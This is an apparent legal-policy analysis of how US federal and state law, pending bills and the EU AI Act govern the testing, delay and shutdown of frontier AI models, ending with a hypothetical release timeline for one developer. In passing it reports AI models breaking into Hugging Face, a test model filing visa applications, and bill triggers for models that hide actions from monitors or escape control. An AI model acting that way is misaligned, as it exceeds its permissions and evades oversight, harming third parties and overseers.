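Clayton has no evident legal power to make a developer submit a model. His office oversees the intelligence agencies and does not license or inspect private companies' products, and a presidential announcement can't give him that power. Some of his colleagues can do more in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and testimony, Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, and Bessent's department administers sanctions. The force can encourage them to use those powers together, but each must stay within the limits set by the statute that grants his powers.

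Clayton has publicly repeated the argument that won in May. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It ends on about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

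*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders nonetheless told AI companies that reporting incidents late and failing to take responsibility would "not be tolerated". The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the September accord.

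The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement, especially against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. The task force can prosecute people who break existing laws, but those laws do not make it a crime to release an unreviewed model.

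### What the choice costs

Developers can refuse review, and those that accept it are at a disadvantage because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein point out, they release their models later than those that refuse. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the security benefit is worth the delay. When a developer refuses, the government also knows less about its model.

Because the standards are secret, officials can more easily favour some companies without being detected. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Just Security notes that officials and a developer could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. Other businesses would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned such arrangements could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

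Terms can also differ between companies, as they did for OpenAI and Anthropic in June. Some of the difference reflected what had happened to each company, but without a published standard, neither could show that officials had treated it worse than the other.

Cancelling the order in May would not have avoided this problem. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless", because officials would still have sought access to models through private channels. Making review compulsory would not necessarily solve it either. Just Security argues that a mandatory version of the same process would entrench the leading companies further. To prevent that, Congress would also have to set criteria that companies can read and give them a way to challenge the result.

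## What powers would the bills before Congress add?

Members of Congress have put forward four main proposals on frontier models since September 2025. Each would make mandatory some of what the government now requests. Only the oldest would make developers submit their models to a federal agency, and only the FRONTIER Act would let officials hold back an unreleased model because it is dangerous. None had become law by early December 2026.

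The bills' sponsors disagree about what current law lacks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want test data so that Congress can decide how to regulate. Representative Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed public reporting and private audits, then added emergency orders.

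### A duty to submit models

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, a developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

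A developer that refused to give the department a finished model's weights could not lawfully release the model, and it would owe the fines even if it kept the model on its own servers. If it handed over the weights and the tests showed that the model could help design a pathogen, the department could not use the bill to stop the release, because the bill makes release conditional on the developer's cooperation, not on the test result.

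The bill does not explain what taking part involves or how long a test may last. If the department decided that taking part means completing the tests, developers would face a waiting period with no limit. The bill also gives developers no chance to contest a demand before fines begin, although the Supreme Court required such a chance for hotels asked for their records in *Patel*. It has no section on judicial review, so a developer would have to rely on the general rules of the Administrative Procedure Act.

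### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June, eight days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages, only some of which are about frontier models.

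The draft would write CAISI into law for three years and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. Developers would have to publish the results of their own catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they released a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million would also have to give private auditors licensed by CAISI access to their records and systems. But CAISI could not demand a model for its own tests, and no government could regulate an activity using what a developer had given CAISI about it.

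Neither the draft's reporting rules nor its long list of CAISI's duties lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. The draft does require CAISI's director to report to Congress by January 2028 on any gaps in the centre's legal authority. The drafters apparently suspected there were gaps but had not decided how to fill them.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. The White House was another obstacle because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

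On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It keeps the public reports and private audits, moves oversight from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and gives the Commerce secretary an emergency power that works in three stages:

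1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that it will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary finds that there is no time.
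2. A provisional order can then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to justify the order and share all the information it relied on.
3. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

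This procedure would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June, because the company could have seen the government's evidence and made Commerce defend it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's argument that the flaws Fable found were already known would therefore have helped its case, but its argument that other models could find them would not have.

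Anthropic would still have had trouble getting to court. The FRONTIER Act generally bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and the June order lasted only 18 days. The exception is for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that did not dispute the statute's constitutionality but thought an order was retaliation for its speech might have to wait. If releasing a model counts as speech, 45 days without judicial review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*.

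### An order to shut a model down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on the same day, would apply after something has gone wrong. It would cover companies that offer a model as an online service, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. They would have to be able to cut off users and shut the model down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who says no law now guarantees that developers can do this.

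The bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, if a model caused ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, hid its actions from a monitoring system, or escaped control. It does not require testing before release.

The sponsors cited OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. It is unclear whether their bill would have covered that incident. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the incident a "testing scare", and the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The government could argue that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once the model attacks someone else's computers, but the drafters should write that into the bill.

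| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50m revenue; more duties above $500m | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties for large and very large ones | Large providers of online models | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations for commercial use |
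| Report facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, about incidents | Yes |
| Hand over test results | Yes, mainly by publishing them | Yes, mainly by publishing them | Possibly, by subpoena | Yes, on request |
| Give access for testing | To private auditors | To private verifiers, for very large developers | No | Yes, to the government, including weights |
| Delay a release | Only to enforce reporting duties, through a court | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No | Until the developer cooperates |
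| Withdraw a model | No stated emergency power | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, after an incident | Only if the developer stops cooperating |
| Who decides | CAISI; Attorney General enforces | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | Energy secretary |
| Time limits | Incident reports in 15 days | Incident reports in 72 hours; orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable | Incident reports in 15 days; orders have no end date | None for tests; programme ends after seven years |
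| Penalties | Up to $1m a day | Up to $1m a day; $10m a day for breaking an order, and prison if wilful | Up to $2m a day; $20m a day for breaking an order | At least $1m a day |
| Court review | When the government sues | Final orders, in the federal district court in Washington | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | No special provision |
| Position | Discussion draft | H.R. 9925, referred to two House committees | H.R. 9917, introduced in the House | S. 2938, referred to a Senate committee |

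LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral in September 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed none on the FRONTIER Act after July. There is no sign of a vote on any of the bills since. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What developers have asked for

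In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making testing by CAISI mandatory, but none of the four proposals would do that. The June draft would give CAISI more money and a legal basis, but leave the compulsory examinations to private auditors. Hawley and Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory but assign it to the Energy Department, which would have to build a new programme alongside CAISI's.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a government power to block unsafe deployments, with protection against favouritism. Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this proposal. It would require the secretary to give written reasons for a final order, state what would end it, and publish it with any necessary redactions. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

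Those rules would make favouritism easier to detect, but they leave the secretary a lot of discretion. He must consult the under secretary but need not follow the advice. A final order requires a technical assessment only if Commerce has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who wants to keep that discretion has a reason not to publish any. The bill also does not require officials to treat equally capable models alike. A developer could complain of unequal treatment under the usual ban on arbitrary decisions, but only after a final order.

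Both companies have an interest in these proposals. They already give models to government testers, so a legal duty would change less for them than for a competitor that does not. This interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, though a rule that suits OpenAI can still be good policy.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a testing duty worry that it would favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require the use of licensed verifiers only for developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This protects smaller firms, but a company that spent $20 billion and earned only $4 billion would also be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to train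 dangerous models with less computing power. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold.

The burden on open-weight models is harder to avoid. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's wording, a start-up that downloaded a very large open model and substantially modified it for sale would have the same duties and face the same minimum fine as the company that trained it. Congress could exempt such firms unless they made the model more dangerous. Congress could do less about copies of the original model that other people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to modified versions of a model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Requiring tests before publication would avoid that problem but raise the free-speech objection again.

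The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might require a test of each model before release without setting a deadline, which would make delay a serious problem. The Obernolte–Trahan bill largely avoids delay because its verifiers examine the company at least every six months and do not approve individual models. But a verifier could finish its report in January and the developer could release a much more capable model in March. The bill requires a supplemental report if the verifier decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, but that report could come after the release. A short test of each major model, with release allowed automatically at the deadline, would deal with this gap better.

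Another concern, noted by TechRepublic, is that shutdown orders could suddenly cut businesses off from a model they depend on. The Kill Switch Act would direct officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version.

Officials could also misuse any power to stop a model. This objection would be decisive if the government otherwise had no such power, but Commerce took two models offline in June with no hearing and little public explanation. A statute requiring evidence, reasons and an end date would leave officials less freedom than they claimed then. The long wait for a judge under the FRONTIER Act is still a serious weakness, which Congress could fix by allowing an emergency appeal within days.

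Agency capacity may be the hardest problem to solve. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, points out that the bill provides no new funding and predicts that its duty to provide information would grow into active regulation. The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to private verifiers hired by the developers. That creates a conflict of interest, although the verifiers would need a federal licence and could lose it if models they had passed turned out to be unsafe. There may also be too few qualified organisations. The duty on very large developers to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after Commerce had licensed one with room for clients, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified.

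The case for a narrow statutory testing duty seems strong. Developers can refuse voluntary review, and the government has already shown that, even without a clear statute, it will act against models. None of the four proposals combines compulsory government testing with a short deadline and quick access to a court.

### What a pending bill shows about existing law

A developer resisting an order under an older statute could argue that Congress would not be considering these bills if the government already had the power. Courts sometimes give weight to this kind of argument. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court noted that Congress had refused in 1947 to allow seizures to settle labour disputes. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programmes against the agency.

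Congress has not rejected these four proposals, and a bill can stall simply because its committee is busy. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court called a proposal that never became law a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting an earlier statute. One reason is that legislators may have thought existing law already covered the point, and this applies to the Remote Access Security Act too.

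All four bills would require reports of some kind, but the government can probably already demand many of these under the Defense Production Act. The proposed duty to hand over model weights is more likely to add a new power, because it is doubtful that any current statute supports such a demand.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such action unless that law refers to the section. A government lawyer could fairly quote this clause as some evidence that existing law may already authorise such action, since Obernolte and Trahan would have had less reason to write it if they were sure that no other law applied, though they may only have been careful.

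If the clause became law, a president who ignored it would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest, and the developer could sue immediately. But the clause covers only actions that rest in whole or substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Commerce gave a different reason, the danger that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could give the same reason, and a court would then have to decide whether it was the real one.

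## What must a frontier developer do before releasing a model today?

No federal law in force requires every developer to submit a frontier model before release. The duties that apply to all large developers come mainly from three state laws. California's already applies, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to provide information about a model, but not to hand over the model itself.

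Federal officials may also ask for early access, but a request under the June order is not binding. The developer may also have agreed to testing in a contract, which binds only that company and usually covers only the product it is selling. A few federal demands do bind the company that receives them, such as an is-informed letter from BIS or a civil investigative demand that a court has enforced.

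### California, New York and Illinois

The three laws share most of their wording. They cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties and nearly all the penalties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
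|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with parts delayed to 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably from 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
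| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Must the developer submit the model? | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities, assesses models for them, protects unreleased weights, and uses outside evaluators. The company decides what to promise, but breaking its own framework violates the law. If a developer writes "CAISI will test every major model before release" in its framework, that voluntary test becomes a duty that California's attorney general can enforce.

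The developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. If the company relied on CAISI's tests for those assessments, it would probably have to disclose CAISI's role. This disclosure would be a partial exception to the secrecy of federal review, although the company may redact details to protect trade secrets or national security.

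When this report is due depends on what "deploy" means. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a CAISI test does not trigger the report. Giving it to a bank so it can search its own software for flaws probably does count, because the bank is using the model rather than evaluating it. The report would then be due when trusted partners get access, which may be weeks before the public launch.

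State law covers less hacking than the June order. All three states set the same scale of harm for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). The risk counts only if the model contributes to that harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A model that helps a human hacker break into a bank may fall outside this definition even if the NSA would designate it a covered frontier model.

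The incident-reporting rules are also narrow. The theft of a model's weights is reportable in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A developer would probably have to report a similar incident only if the models had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

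New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of California's law and adds a registration requirement. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the state's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

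The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Filing it looks a little like applying for a licence, but nothing in the Act lets the state refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which a large developer would barely notice. The state office can write rules that require more reporting, and could use them to get much more detail about a model. But its power is to require "reporting or publication", and it would be hard to use that to make a developer hand over the model itself.

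Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The state House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its framework and reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this check, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid copying. The Act does not mention access to the model, though an auditor might argue that it needs to run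 the model to check the developer's test results. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report.

Illinois's reports on new models seem to begin in 2027, because the bill delays the framework and the audits until 2028 but gives no separate date for the reports. The date is slightly unclear, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, puts it in 2028. The difference hardly affects a developer that operates in all three states, because California and New York will require the same report anyway.

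### Can the administration displace these laws?

The administration wants one national standard for AI. Congress has not enacted one, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

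An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president's instruction that rests on no statute or treaty does not have that status. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death-row prisoner's case, even though an international court had ruled that the United States must provide that review. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with airline deregulation and vehicle-emissions rules, where Congress displaced state law. SB 53 therefore binds developers until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

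The task force needs a legal argument that would persuade a judge. Its founding memo, described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, mentions unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. Both arguments look weak against the three frontier laws. On interstate commerce, the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. On conflict, there is no general federal rule on frontier models, and a developer can join the voluntary federal programme and still file its state reports.

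In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation if Congress has authorized it to, but a policy statement only explains how the agency reads the law. This one was still a proposal in late November.

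The federal government has had more success against state AI laws through pressure than through legal argument. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming the law violated equal protection (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled. In Utah, the White House told a Republican state senator that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither episode helps a developer that has broken a state law already in force.

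Congress could override the states, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would do so in part. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three laws. But on 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Her version now has the better prospects because Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

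The industry argues for a national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at a panel on 1 December that states could define AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair worry about AI law in general, but so far it applies less to frontier models, because the three states use nearly identical definitions and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline.

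### Selling in the European Union

A US developer that offers its model in the European Union must also comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data, test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove the duties that come with systemic risk. The developer does not need approval before launch, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, whereas American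 agencies only request such access. Since then, the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A release in March 2027

Suppose a San Francisco company called Alder earned $2 billion in 2026. It already sells an older frontier model throughout the United States. Its new model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alder plans to give trusted partners remote access on 1 March 2027 and the public on 29 March. It has decided to take part in federal review.

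| Date | What Alder does | Is it a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Files disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, pays the fees due, and checks that its framework covers the new model | Yes, under state law |
| Mid-January | Asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model | No |
| 30 January to 1 March | Gives the government access and discusses which partners should receive the model | No, apart from any terms it has signed |
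| By 1 March | Publishes its report on the model | Yes, under state law |
| 1 March | Gives trusted partners access | No; its contracts with them set the terms |
| 29 March | Releases the model to the public | No, but it must publish a new report if it has substantially modified the model |
| Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Sends all three states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models | Yes, under state law |
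| From 1 January 2028 | Hires an independent auditor each year | Yes, under Illinois law |

During the federal test, officials may ask Alder for a version of the model with fewer safeguards, details of its architecture and the results of Alder's own red-teaming. Alder can agree to some of these requests and refuse others. The requests may change during the test, because the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day study of how to handle AI ends around 12 February.

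Suppose that on 20 February the federal testers find that the model can break into a practice copy of a utility's network with no human help. An official asks Alder to postpone the public release by two weeks. Alder may lawfully refuse, because no federal official can order it to wait. But if Alder has promised in its published framework not to release a model with that ability until certain safeguards are ready, state law requires it to keep that promise, so it would have to wait because of the testers' finding.

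Commerce could interrupt this schedule with an export-control letter at any stage. In January the letter would probably cover the weights, where the government's legal position is strongest, and it could keep Alder's foreign engineers from finishing the model. In early March it could bar access by foreign partners and the foreign staff of American partners. After 29 March it would resemble the order against Anthropic. The government's legal position would be weaker by then, but Alder would have far more customers to lose, and the possible penalties would make it very risky to disobey.

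Alder can reduce the damage by collecting information on customers' nationality before launch, so that it can keep serving verified Americans. It should also have an older model ready for everyone else. A letter would not suspend Alder's duties under state law, so it would still have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

### If Alder declines federal review

Alder's state duties all stay the same. If the model is ready, Alder can skip the government's 30-day period, give partners access on 30 January and release the model to the public on 27 February. Its report would then be due by 30 January. If outside evaluators played no part in its assessments, Alder would have to state that in the report.

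Alder should first check what it has already promised. If it promised a test in its framework or marketing, it cannot safely skip the test. A contract with a federal customer may also require a separate test of the version the customer buys.

By declining, Alder gives up the chance to correct a mistake before officials act on it. If Commerce heard about a jailbreak on 28 February, its officials would know the model mainly from other people's reports. Alder could offer them its own test records within hours if it had already prepared them.

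### If Alder publishes its weights

Now suppose Alder wants to post the weights on a public website on 29 March, after giving partners remote access on 1 March. Making a model available for copying or modification also counts as deployment, so the state reports are due on the same dates as before.

Commerce would have to act before 29 March, because published weights fall outside the EAR. A letter on 26 March requiring a licence to export the weights would in practice stop publication altogether, since Alder could not post the files publicly for Americans alone. Alder's free-speech argument would be strongest then, but it would have only three days to put it to a judge. It could gain time by telling officials the publication date well in advance, though that would also give them longer to prepare a letter.

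After publication, Alder must still report incidents it learns about, but it will learn about far fewer because the model runs on other people's computers. A start-up that fine-tunes the weights might become a frontier developer too, since the states count the original training run towards the 10^26 threshold. The laws are unclear on whether that applies when somebody else did the original training. With revenue below $500 million, the start-up would have to file a basic report and incident reports but would not face the large civil penalties.

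### What to get in writing

Alder should settle the terms of the test before 30 January, while it can still refuse access without disruption. It should ask for a written promise of confidentiality, preferably in a cooperative research agreement, and mark its trade secrets as such. The promise needs exceptions for disclosures that state law requires. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, but New York's has no such clause. A federal secrecy term without exceptions could therefore prevent Alder from reporting an incident that New York requires it to report.

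The safest access is through accounts on Alder's own servers for named testers, with a log of what they do. If officials insist on a copy of the weights, the agreement should specify where they will keep it, who can use it and when they will delete it. The agreement should also state the exact version under test, whether its safeguards are on, which dangers the testers will look for, and when they will stop. Alder's engineers should be able to check the set-up.

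The hardest term to negotiate will be how the government may use the findings. Alder would like to bar testers from passing results to BIS or the FTC, but an agency is unlikely to agree to withhold evidence of a serious danger from the rest of the government. Alder is more likely to get a written copy of any adverse finding and, except in emergencies, a few days to respond before another agency relies on it.

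If an official asks for a delay, Alder should ask for a written statement of which finding prompted the request, which agency is making it, what law the agency would rely on if Alder refused, how long the delay would last and what would end it. If Alder agrees, it should keep a separate record of its reasons, because a court would want to know whether it waited out of caution or because of a threat. If the request comes by telephone, as it often does, Alder should email the official a note of the call the same day and ask him to correct any errors.
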